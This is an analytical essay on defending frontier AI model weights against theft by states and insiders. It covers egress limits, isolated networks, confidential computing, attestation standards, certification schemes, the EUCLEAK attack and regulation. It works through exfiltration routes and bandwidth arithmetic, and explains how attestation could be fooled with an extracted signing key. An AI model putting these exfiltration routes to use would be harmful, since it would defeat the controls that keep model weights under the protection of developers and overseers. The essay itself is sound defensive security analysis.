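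The limit can be low for a service that sends only text, but images and video need much higher limits. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 3.2 megabits a second, and its limit is 4 megabits a second. A thief would need 46 days to steal the weights using the entire connection, which would cut off every customer, or about 230 days using only the spare capacity. But if the developer had ten such sites, each with its own limit and its own copy of the weights, a thief inside all ten could copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

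In 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the egress limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of its network. It published no figure for the limits, but one benefit doesn't depend on how low they are. Anthropic said that introducing them had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

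The experts RAND consulted disagreed about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and saw little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The two groups may have had different networks in mind. A server that sends text to customers can work with a low limit, but a research cluster that exchanges data with other sites all day needs a higher one. If a cluster legitimately sends out 2 terabytes a day, its limit must be at least 185 megabits a second, and a thief could hide a complete copy of the weights in a day's traffic.

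Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assume that the weights are much larger than the data that needs to leave the protected area, and they require other controls if that isn't true. Developers can reduce the outgoing data by moving systems that need a lot of it inside the protected area, sending out summaries instead of full results, or removing the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

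An intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch off a limit set in software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, as RAND does from SL4 upwards. Even a perfect network limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a solid-state drive.

### Isolated networks

A network with no outside connection has an egress limit of zero. This hinders all remote attackers, including states, because they must first get a person or a device into the building. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to such a network, and that its egress limits were helping it prepare.

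States have overcome this obstacle before. RAND cites press reports about Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the site with a USB device, and had to break into five suppliers beforehand. An AI research cluster also needs mechanics, spare parts and software updates.

Isolation slows research more than any of the other controls. Researchers can't download a new program or look up an error message on the machine they are using, and they can't work from home. The draft SL5 standard would let distant offices join the isolated network over encrypted links, but each office would have to meet the same building rules. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.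 They are still unsure whether such links can withstand an attack by a state.

A model with outside users can't be completely isolated. The one-way hardware in RAND's 2026 design for secure inference centres could deliver questions without letting anything out, but the answers need an outgoing path. An intruder could try to send the weights out the same way, so that path needs a limit as well.

### Vetting and monitoring staff

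All the controls described so far depend on trusted people, such as the approver or the engineer who maintains the egress limit. Vetting is meant to keep spies out of these jobs, and monitoring is meant to catch employees who turn against the company later.

Loyal employees can also become a risk. RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to reveal which country they work for. The recruiter may instead use a cover story that suits the employee's views, such as posing as a transparency campaigner to someone who thinks AI companies should be more open. A recruiter can also persuade someone to do a small favour that breaks the rules and then threaten to report it. Background checks before hiring can't detect recruitment that happens later.

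Under the draft SL5 standard, the company holds verified interviews with applicants for the two most sensitive of the five job levels and also interviews their references. Monitoring ranges from occasional checks of criminal records and accounts to close observation of what people do on the most sensitive systems. Security staff share information with the legal and human resources departments, because some insiders show signs of conflict at work before they do anything suspicious on a computer. RAND's SL4 benchmark adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

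False alarms are a serious drawback of monitoring employees. Suppose 2 of a company's 2,000 employees are spies, and monitoring flags 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 2 spies and 20 honest people, so more than nine in ten suspects would be innocent. Investigating this many colleagues could damage trust in a research group, and some good candidates would refuse to work under such conditions. A trained agent who does an ordinary job for years may still avoid every alarm, so it makes sense to combine vetting with controls that limit what any one person can do.

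### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing addresses the main weakness of ordinary encryption, which is that the machine's operator can read the weights once the server has decrypted them. It uses a hardware-isolated area called a trusted execution environment. Even the server's operating system can't read the memory in this area, and the hardware switches off the debugging tools that would otherwise reveal what happens inside. A model loads in five steps:

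1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the data centre. The key stays in a separate key service.
2. The server starts the isolated area and loads the software that will run the model.
3. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key of its own. This signed proof is called an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it releases the key in a form that only the isolated area can read.
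5. The software decrypts the weights inside the isolated area and runs the model there.

The main processor and the AI chips are separate devices, so the protection has to cover both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. Some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can create their own isolated area. If a chip can't, or the operator doesn't use the feature, the system treats the chip as an extension of the isolated area on the main processor.

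Confidential computing is designed mainly to protect weights from the operator of a rented data centre and from intruders who have taken over the server's operating system. It could also restrict access by the developer's own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for dangerous models, a developer could keep the weights isolated from the start of training, so that even the developer could never read them directly.

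The attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. The key service will still release the key if the approved software has a flaw that reveals the weights. It will also release the key to a malicious program if an insider can add that program to the approved list. RAND therefore wants developers to audit and sign all the code that runs inside the isolated area.

In 2024 the experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though they did not yet consider it ready for everyday use. The large cloud companies now offer versions of it, but *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most models run without it. The paper puts the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent and notes that a single unprotected machine breaks the protection of the whole group. A model spread over many chips in several data centres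 is therefore much harder to protect than one that fits on a single server.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing keys to AI weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works. The standard is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own computers, perhaps because the data must stay in their country. A contract can forbid the customer to copy the weights, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing that once the file has left its servers.

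The customer receives encrypted weights. When the software that will run the model starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, the service that controls release of the decryption key. The hardware then produces an attestation that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the software and a temporary key for receiving the answer. Because the challenge works only once, nobody can reuse an old attestation. The broker checks the signatures, whether the attestation is fresh and whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind it. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this software can open it.

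The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. The broker would then refuse the next request for a key, but it couldn't take back weights that someone had already copied in readable form.

The standard comes with 91 public tests, which show that the reference software follows its own rules. The tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. In the public demonstration, the broker and the protected software run in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. A company that passes all 91 tests has therefore learned nothing about its own hardware and needs a separate test on the machine it plans to use. OPAQUE says it has carried out the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but this is the company's own account of a preview version.

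The broker also trusts any valid signature, a limitation that better software tests can't remove. Help Net Security points out that a signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware. An attacker with that key could make an ordinary computer look like an approved one and receive the key to the weights.

This concern is realistic because researchers with physical access to servers showed in 2025 and 2026 that they could defeat protections in widely used confidential computing hardware. OPAQUE refers to this research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Jain and colleagues describe a related weakness in the AI chips, which control access to their memory but store the weights there unencrypted. Someone who tampers with the device to get around this control may be able to read the weights.

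Physical attacks require access to the machine, so they are a small risk from a criminal on another continent but a much larger one when the suspected thief owns the building, which is the case the Weight Custody Manifest is meant for. A state that hosts a foreign model in its own data centre has unlimited physical access and plenty of time. Confidential computing is therefore better suited to a guarded building that the developer trusts than to the premises of an untrusted customer.

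### Hardware that never releases the weights

The special devices that RAND proposed in 2024 would go further, because each would work like an HSM that holds the whole model and has no command for exporting the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible projects by importance. They placed a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth and confidential computing fourth, perhaps because confidential computing already exists and needs only improvement.

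Such a device would remove much of the need to trust administrators, since even they couldn't use it to export the file. It would also make a low egress limit much easier to enforce, because the designers could build the outgoing connection to carry little more than text. A thief would have to attack the device physically or copy the model's behaviour through its answers.

Such a device would be difficult to build. The largest models need many chips, which use a lot of power and sometimes fail. The device would have trouble telling apart a technician who opens the case to replace a chip and a thief who opens it to read one. If it erased its contents whenever someone opened it, each repair would require loading the weights again, so the developer would have to keep another copy elsewhere, which thieves would then target. The device would suit a finished model far better than research, where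 people constantly change the weights and want to examine them.

Until such hardware exists, software can at least make stolen memory contents less useful. Jain and colleagues built a program that scatters the weights across a chip's memory, so that someone who reads the memory from outside gets disordered fragments. They say the program is meant to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and acknowledge that an attacker who controls the server's operating system could defeat it.

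### Lessons from signing keys and cryptocurrency

Other organisations already protect digital secrets that would be extremely valuable to a thief. A root signing key certifies other keys, which are used to prove that a website or software update is genuine. Whoever holds a cryptocurrency key can spend the money it controls.

| | Root signing key | Cryptocurrency key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
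| Size | A few thousand bytes at most | 32 bytes | About 2 terabytes |
| Use | Rare | Once per payment | Constant |
| What has to leave the hardware | A signature | A signature | The model's answers |
| Remedy after theft | Withdraw the key and issue a new one | Move any money that is left | None |

Both kinds of key are small enough to stay permanently inside dedicated hardware. The device receives a document or a payment, signs it internally and returns only the signature. A two-terabyte weight file is about 60 billion times the size of a 32-byte key, too large for any such device to hold. The owner of a root key can also keep its device switched off in a safe for most of the year, whereas inference servers read the weights again for every token they produce.

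Dedicated hardware helps only if people use it. RAND describes malicious code added to a widely used software package in 2018 to steal Bitcoin and the keys to digital wallets. Nobody discovered the code for nearly two months, by which time it had been included in 8 million downloads. It could reach keys stored on ordinary computers, however small the keys were.

A thief may not need the key. In another of RAND's examples, malicious software waited for users to copy the address of a cryptocurrency wallet and replaced it with the attacker's. A user who didn't notice would authorise a payment to the attacker, and even a perfectly secure signing device would sign it. Similarly, an HSM that releases the key to encrypted weights to any server with the right permission will release it even if a thief controls that server.

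Some practices for protecting valuable keys work as well for weights. Developers can require several people for sensitive operations, give the protected system as few functions as possible, and record each use. They can also treat the keys that decrypt the weights like root signing keys, because those keys, unlike the weights, are small enough to stay in dedicated hardware.

The remedies for a stolen key don't work for stolen weights. Microsoft could stop the misuse of its stolen signing key by withdrawing it. If a developer withdrew the key to its encrypted weights, servers couldn't load the model again, but a thief with a decrypted copy could still use it.

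After a theft, a developer may be able to do no more than recognise its own model. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that let the owner trace where a copy came from, and found that they needed few resources and were reasonably hard to remove. Such a mark could help in a lawsuit against a company that sold access to a stolen model. It would be much less useful against a state that ran the model only on its own secret computers, because the developer would never get a copy to examine.

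## What assurance could speak to theft by a state?

People outside the company can't see whether an egress limit or a two-person rule actually protects model weights, so they depend on assurance. The value of that assurance depends on which attacker it specifies, who does the checking, what access the checkers have, and what result would count as a failure. The table compares ISO 27001 with schemes from defence contracting, product certification and banking.

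| Scheme | Attacker | Who checks | Access | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (management systems) | None | A certifier the organisation pays | Interviews and samples of records | A requirement of the standard not met |
| CMMC Level 3 (US defence contractors) | Advanced attackers, generally states | Government assessors | Staff, documents and systems in scope | A required measure missing |
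| Common Criteria (products) | A grade of attacker set for each evaluation | A laboratory the maker pays | The product and its design documents | A false claim, or an attack that works in the laboratory |
| CBEST and TIBER-EU (financial firms) | Groups likely to attack this firm | Hired testers, with the regulator watching | Live systems | No formal pass mark, but testers may reach an agreed target |

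Nobody designed these schemes for model weights, but each of the last three has something that ISO 27001 lacks.

### Defence contractors

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes enhanced security requirements, SP 800-172, for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST wrote that the 2021 edition protects information linked to critical programmes or high-value assets from the "advanced persistent threat", an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, associates the term with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

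This description doesn't specify the attacker's budget or number of people, so it fits both of RAND's classes of state attacker, even though an OC5 operation can cost a hundred times as much as an OC4 one. A company that meets SP 800-172 can say what kind of attacker it prepared for, but not how strong an attacker it could stop.

The US Defense Department makes some of these requirements binding through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For Level 3, the highest, a contractor must meet 110 basic requirements and 24 from SP 800-172, according to Secureframe's *CMMC Level 3*, a vendor's guide. It may submit a plan to meet some of them later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the contractor needs a final Level 2 certificate from a private assessor, with no unfinished items, before it can ask for a Level 3 assessment by DIBCAC, the department's assessment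 centre.

The National Law Review reproduces some of the 24 requirements. For example, only equipment that the organisation owns, provisions or issues may connect to its systems, and staff must have training on advanced attackers when they join and at least once a year. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 also requires two people to authorise sensitive operations, but the department did not select this requirement for Level 3, so a contractor could pass without one of the most useful controls against a bribed employee.

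In *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, the third revision of SP 800-172, Pillitteri and Ross (2026) write that nobody expects agencies to select every requirement. Agencies choose according to their mission and their assessment of the risks. The customer who would suffer from the theft decides which protections are necessary, whereas under ISO 27001 the company that has to pay for them decides.

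The consequences of failure are also clearer. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), officials will not award or extend a contract that requires CMMC unless the contractor has a passing result. But a contractor fails if it lacks a required measure, not if someone breaks in. Level 3 includes a yearly penetration test but doesn't specify how capable the testers must be.

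It is too early to tell whether Level 3 prevents thefts. Greenberg Traurig expected it to appear in requests for bids from November 2026, so there is hardly any record of results. The eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, also still ties CMMC to the February 2021 edition of the standard, which the new revision replaced in May 2026.

CMMC covers the systems that hold the government's information. An AI developer could pass Level 3 for a military project and keep the weights of its commercial models on systems that the assessment did not cover.

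### Certified products

A developer that can't get its whole company certified as secure against a state can at least buy certified parts, such as the hardware security module that holds its encryption keys. Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating the security of such products. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the usual procedure. The maker writes a "security target", which defines what the evaluation covers and what the product must do, and supplies evidence that the product meets it. A private laboratory checks the evidence against the target, tests the product and looks for weaknesses.

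Common Criteria also grades attackers. The laboratory adds up points for the time, skill, equipment, access and knowledge of the product that an attack would take. At the highest grade, the laboratory must try attacks that only a very capable attacker could carry out. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to RAND's classes of attacker, although it applies to a single product.

To test how such products fare after certification, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products to a US database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5 per cent) and 274 of the archived ones (7 per cent). The vulnerability became public after certification in 59 per cent of cases.

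The true share of flawed products is probably higher. The software could link only 684 certificates (13 per cent) to any entry in the database, and 362 of those (53 per cent) had a known vulnerability. The 53 per cent figure is too high an estimate for all certified products, because a product often gets an entry only once someone has found a flaw in it. Smart card makers seldom report flaws to this database. About one in ten of the software's matches was wrong.

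Janovsky and colleagues found that products given more demanding evaluations tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if two things are unrelated, was −0.28 between a product's assurance level and the average severity of its flaws. The correlation with the number of flaws was −0.02, which could easily be chance. The researchers couldn't show that the evaluation caused the difference in severity, since makers may seek high levels mainly for simple products that are easier to secure.

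Makers can also narrow what the laboratory examines. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested that interface, where a state might well start its attack. As with ISO 27001, the company under evaluation pays the evaluator, which Janovsky and colleagues regard as a conflict of interest.

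### EUCLEAK

In 2024 the security company NinjaLab found a flaw in the software on Infineon's security chips, which store secret keys and use them to sign data without revealing the keys. NinjaLab called its attack EUCLEAK. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria.

Each signature combines the secret key *d* with a new secret number *k*. If *h* is a fingerprint of the data, and *r* and *s* are the two public parts of the signature, then

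*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*, so *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*,

with all the arithmetic done modulo a large fixed number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate the key. Infineon's software took a varying amount of time to divide by *k*, and the chip's electromagnetic signals gave away enough about this for NinjaLab to recover the key. The attack needs physical access, costly equipment and a few minutes of measurements.

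If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had a 4 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been only about 4 per cent. This suggests that the laboratories were very poor at finding this flaw. But they probably relied on one another's earlier results, so the 80 evaluations may amount to far fewer independent attempts. EUCLEAK is also famous because the laboratories missed it, and the public never hears about the flaws they catch before a product goes on sale.

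AttackerKB's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024) reports that the flaw also affected older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module. This is the most worrying detail for model weights, because a developer might use such a device to guard keys, and a state trying to steal the weights might get someone into the building.

Certification can delay a repair. Infineon had written a patch by the time NinjaLab published its findings, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security needed updated software and a new certificate.

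FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices and software that encrypt data, relies more on checking fixed minimum requirements. *AI Security Priorities* calls the current version, FIPS 140-3, a foundation for resistance to tampering, but points out that its designers did not explicitly have states in mind. It cites estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist state-level tampering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop.

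The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, both certified to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. If each device had a 10 per cent chance of a flaw known to the attacker, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 per cent. EUCLEAK shows how independence can fail, because products from different brands contained the same Infineon software. A developer that buys from two suppliers therefore has to check what is inside both products.

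### Attack exercises in finance

Banks face some of the same attackers as AI developers, and their regulators have gone beyond checking documents. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. In both, hired testers attack a financial firm in the way its likely enemies would. The exercises follow similar steps:

1. The firm and its regulator agree on which important services the testers should try to reach. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise.
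2. A threat intelligence company studies who is likely to attack the firm and how they work, and turns this into scenarios.
3. The testers carry out the scenarios on live systems, over at least 12 weeks under TIBER-EU. If they get stuck, the group inside the firm can help them along, for example with an employee's account.
4. The testers explain to the defenders what they did, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, which the regulator follows up.

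European Union law now requires the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years.

The results of individual tests stay secret, but the Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of common weaknesses. These include weak or carelessly stored passwords, excessive access rights, missing updates and slow detection. Capita had several of these weaknesses even though it was certified. The summaries don't show how often banks repel the testers.

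#### A repelled test

Suppose ten testers spend 12 weeks, or about 2.3 person-years, attacking a developer and fail to reach the weights. RAND's OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, has about 43 times as much labour. An OC5 operation, with 1,000 people working for three years, has about 1,300 times as much, along with methods the testers don't know. The testers also have to obey the law. They can send employees a false email, but they can't blackmail them or plant an agent among them for five years.

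A repelled test is therefore evidence only about attackers no stronger than the testers. Suppose again that a developer has a 5 per cent chance of being able to resist a state, and that 95 per cent of developers that can resist a state would repel the testers. If 60 per cent of developers that can't resist a state would also repel them, a repelled test raises the probability from 5 to only 8 per cent. If the testers were so strong that only 10 per cent of those developers would repel them, it would rise to 33 per cent. A developer that can't stop a dozen consultants is unlikely to stop a state, so a successful attack by the weaker testers would lower the probability from 5 to 0.7 per cent.

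*AI Security Priorities* says that companies can already buy tests at the level of organised crime (OC3) and some state operations (OC4), but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. It proposes giving testers a head start, such as an insider's password, access to the building, full knowledge of the systems, or a position inside the network that a state would reach with an unknown software flaw. The exercise would then show what could happen once an attacker is inside, without the testers having to spend years and millions getting in.

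Giving the testers a head start also makes it easier to define failure. The developer could put a dummy file in its store, with the same size and protection as the weights, and give the testers administrator rights on a neighbouring machine. The developer would fail the test if a usable copy of the file left the network before the defenders stopped it.

The agenda also suggests that governments run tests, since they know from their own intelligence how states attack. It suggests fixed deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent faults, followed by another test. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers. They disclose that the recommendations could expand the company's market, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendation still seems sound, because the alternative is to wait for a real attack to expose the weaknesses.

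### A security case

No single audit or exercise can show that a developer would withstand an attack by a state, so someone has to combine the evidence. A security case is a document that does this. It states a claim about a named attacker, gives the argument and evidence for the claim, and lists the remaining doubts. Engineers have long written similar documents, called safety cases, for nuclear plants and oil platforms.

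Take a single store that holds 2 terabytes of weights. The developer might claim that a standard state operation (OC4) has at most a 5 per cent chance per year of copying them from that store. The argument could divide the risk among four routes:

| Route | Main protection | Evidence | Doubt | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying over the network | Hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second | Testers with administrator rights try to send out a dummy file | Compression could cut the transfer from 185 days to under 12 | 2% |
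| Insiders | The system picks a second approver at random, and no command returns the file | An outsider reviews every access in the past year | The state may control several employees | 1% |
| Physical theft | Guards, encrypted disks and keys in tamper-resistant hardware | Testers try to carry out a marked disk | The hardware may have a flaw like EUCLEAK | 0.5% |
| Tampered equipment or software | Inspected equipment and signed programs | A laboratory takes sample machines apart | Tampering may be too subtle to find | 1% |

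The chance that at least one route succeeds is at most the sum of the four chances, 4.5 per cent, even if the routes are connected, so the claim seems to hold. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has overlooked a route, and that a state would succeed through it half the time. This raises the upper bound by 5 percentage points, to 9.5 per cent, which is above the claimed limit. When the attacker is strong, uncertainty about the argument itself can easily matter more than the risks included in it.

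The percentages in such a case would be judgements, much like RAND's scores, and a developer could choose convenient ones. The exercise is still useful because critics can see where they disagree. If a reviewer thinks the insider risk is 10 per cent rather than 1, both sides know which controls to examine and what test might settle the matter.

If its scope includes the store, an ISO 27001 certificate would be some evidence of the day-to-day upkeep that all four rows depend on, such as removing the accounts of people who leave, recording changes and following up on faults. This upkeep matters because a test in March is weak evidence about the store in December if anyone could have changed it in the meantime. But the certificate wouldn't directly support any of the four percentages. The case would also cover only one store, and the developer would need separate cases for its backups and inference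 servers.

#### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes fairly close to asking for security cases. For the most dangerous models, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects such an argument to require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. At the highest threshold, when AI can fully automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, the argument must cover users backed by leading states and insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive.

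These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. They would also allow developers to disregard attackers who are bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. The policy doesn't specify what evidence a strong argument needs. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge the arguments.

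Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures that could support such a case. In a company-wide effort that began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. An outside tester could check directly whether the clusters block outgoing traffic. The reduction in access is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't say how many people and programs still have permanent access.

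### What the rules demand

Lawmakers have started to require some protection for weights, but they mostly leave the choice of attacker to the developer.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify which attackers they must protect against, and "adequate" could be read as SL2 or SL4.

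The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is more specific and calls for each developer to set a security goal stating which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. It therefore has to cover states only if the developer expects them to attack, though a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't. A developer can't use an ISO 27001 certificate in place of this goal.

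Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Code's cybersecurity demands extensive but warns that enforcing the Act takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to pay for. An official who can't judge whether an egress limit works may accept certificates instead.

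California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how they take account of national and international standards. The law does not specify how capable an attacker the protections must withstand, and a developer could cite ISO 27001 as one of the standards. Developers must also report serious incidents to California, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A state could copy a model and use it quietly for years, and the developer would not have to report the theft under this law.

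Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2028. If auditors only compare a developer's practice with its own published framework, a developer whose framework leaves out theft by states could pass every year. ISO 27001 auditors face much the same problem. An auditor who could order a test attack would learn far more.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its value as evidence about theft by a state will depend on whether the companies ask their auditors to consider such an attacker, and on what access they give those auditors.

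### Embedded evaluators

An auditor who visits once a year sees a developer that has prepared for the visit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

*AI Security Priorities* had already suggested modelling continuous inspection on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. An inspector who works on site can notice that staff approve each other's requests without reading them, or that an urgent exception made in spring is still open in autumn. Such access would also answer Anthropic's objection that the reviewers who placed the company at or just below SL3 had not seen its internal systems.

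The pledges probably won't do much for the security of weights. Amodei made his proposal in an essay on slowing AI development, where the main concern is what new models can do. An evaluator can study that without seeing who has access to the weight store. Similarly, Anthropic's existing rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports call for experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies in AI models, but don't mention experience in defending a network. The separate yearly review of Anthropic's policy covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

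To say anything about theft, embedded evaluators would need the access logs for the weights, permission to run unannounced tests, and the right to tell the public if the developer refused a request. They would be a new risk, since a state could try to recruit an evaluator just as it would an employee. Developers should therefore vet evaluators as carefully as their own staff. The evaluators don't need to be able to read the weights.

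### Disclosure and secrecy

Evidence convinces outsiders only if they can see some of it, but a detailed account of a developer's defences would also help a thief. Janovsky and colleagues describe how researchers who wanted to attack the chip in a Google security key searched public certification reports for smart cards with similar chips. They practised on a card that was easier to work with and then broke the key, and a state could use public reports on a developer's defences in the same way.

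Secrecy did harm in an earlier case. In 2017 researchers privately told Infineon about ROCA, a flaw in software that generated keys. In June an Austrian organisation warned all EU member states, but the warning named only two products and did not identify the maker of the chip. Estonia, whose national identity cards contained the same faulty software on a different chip, did not learn that it was affected until early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with those cards.

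Developers can publish a good deal without describing their weak points. They can say which class of attacker a test imitated, who carried out the test, how long it lasted, where the testers started and whether they reached the weights. A customer or a legislator could learn a lot from these facts, while a thief would gain little. Developers could also state how many serious faults are still open and how old the oldest one is, and keep the details of each fault for people with a reason to know them, such as vetted assessors or a government agency.

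Someone the developer can't easily influence then needs to read the hidden part. Anthropic's policy describes such an arrangement for its risk reports, in which outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive an almost complete version and publish their opinion of it, including whether the deletions were justified and whether they conceal anything important. But the policy requires this review only if a report covers an exceptionally capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the risk, and Anthropic's leadership and trustees decide whether both conditions are met.
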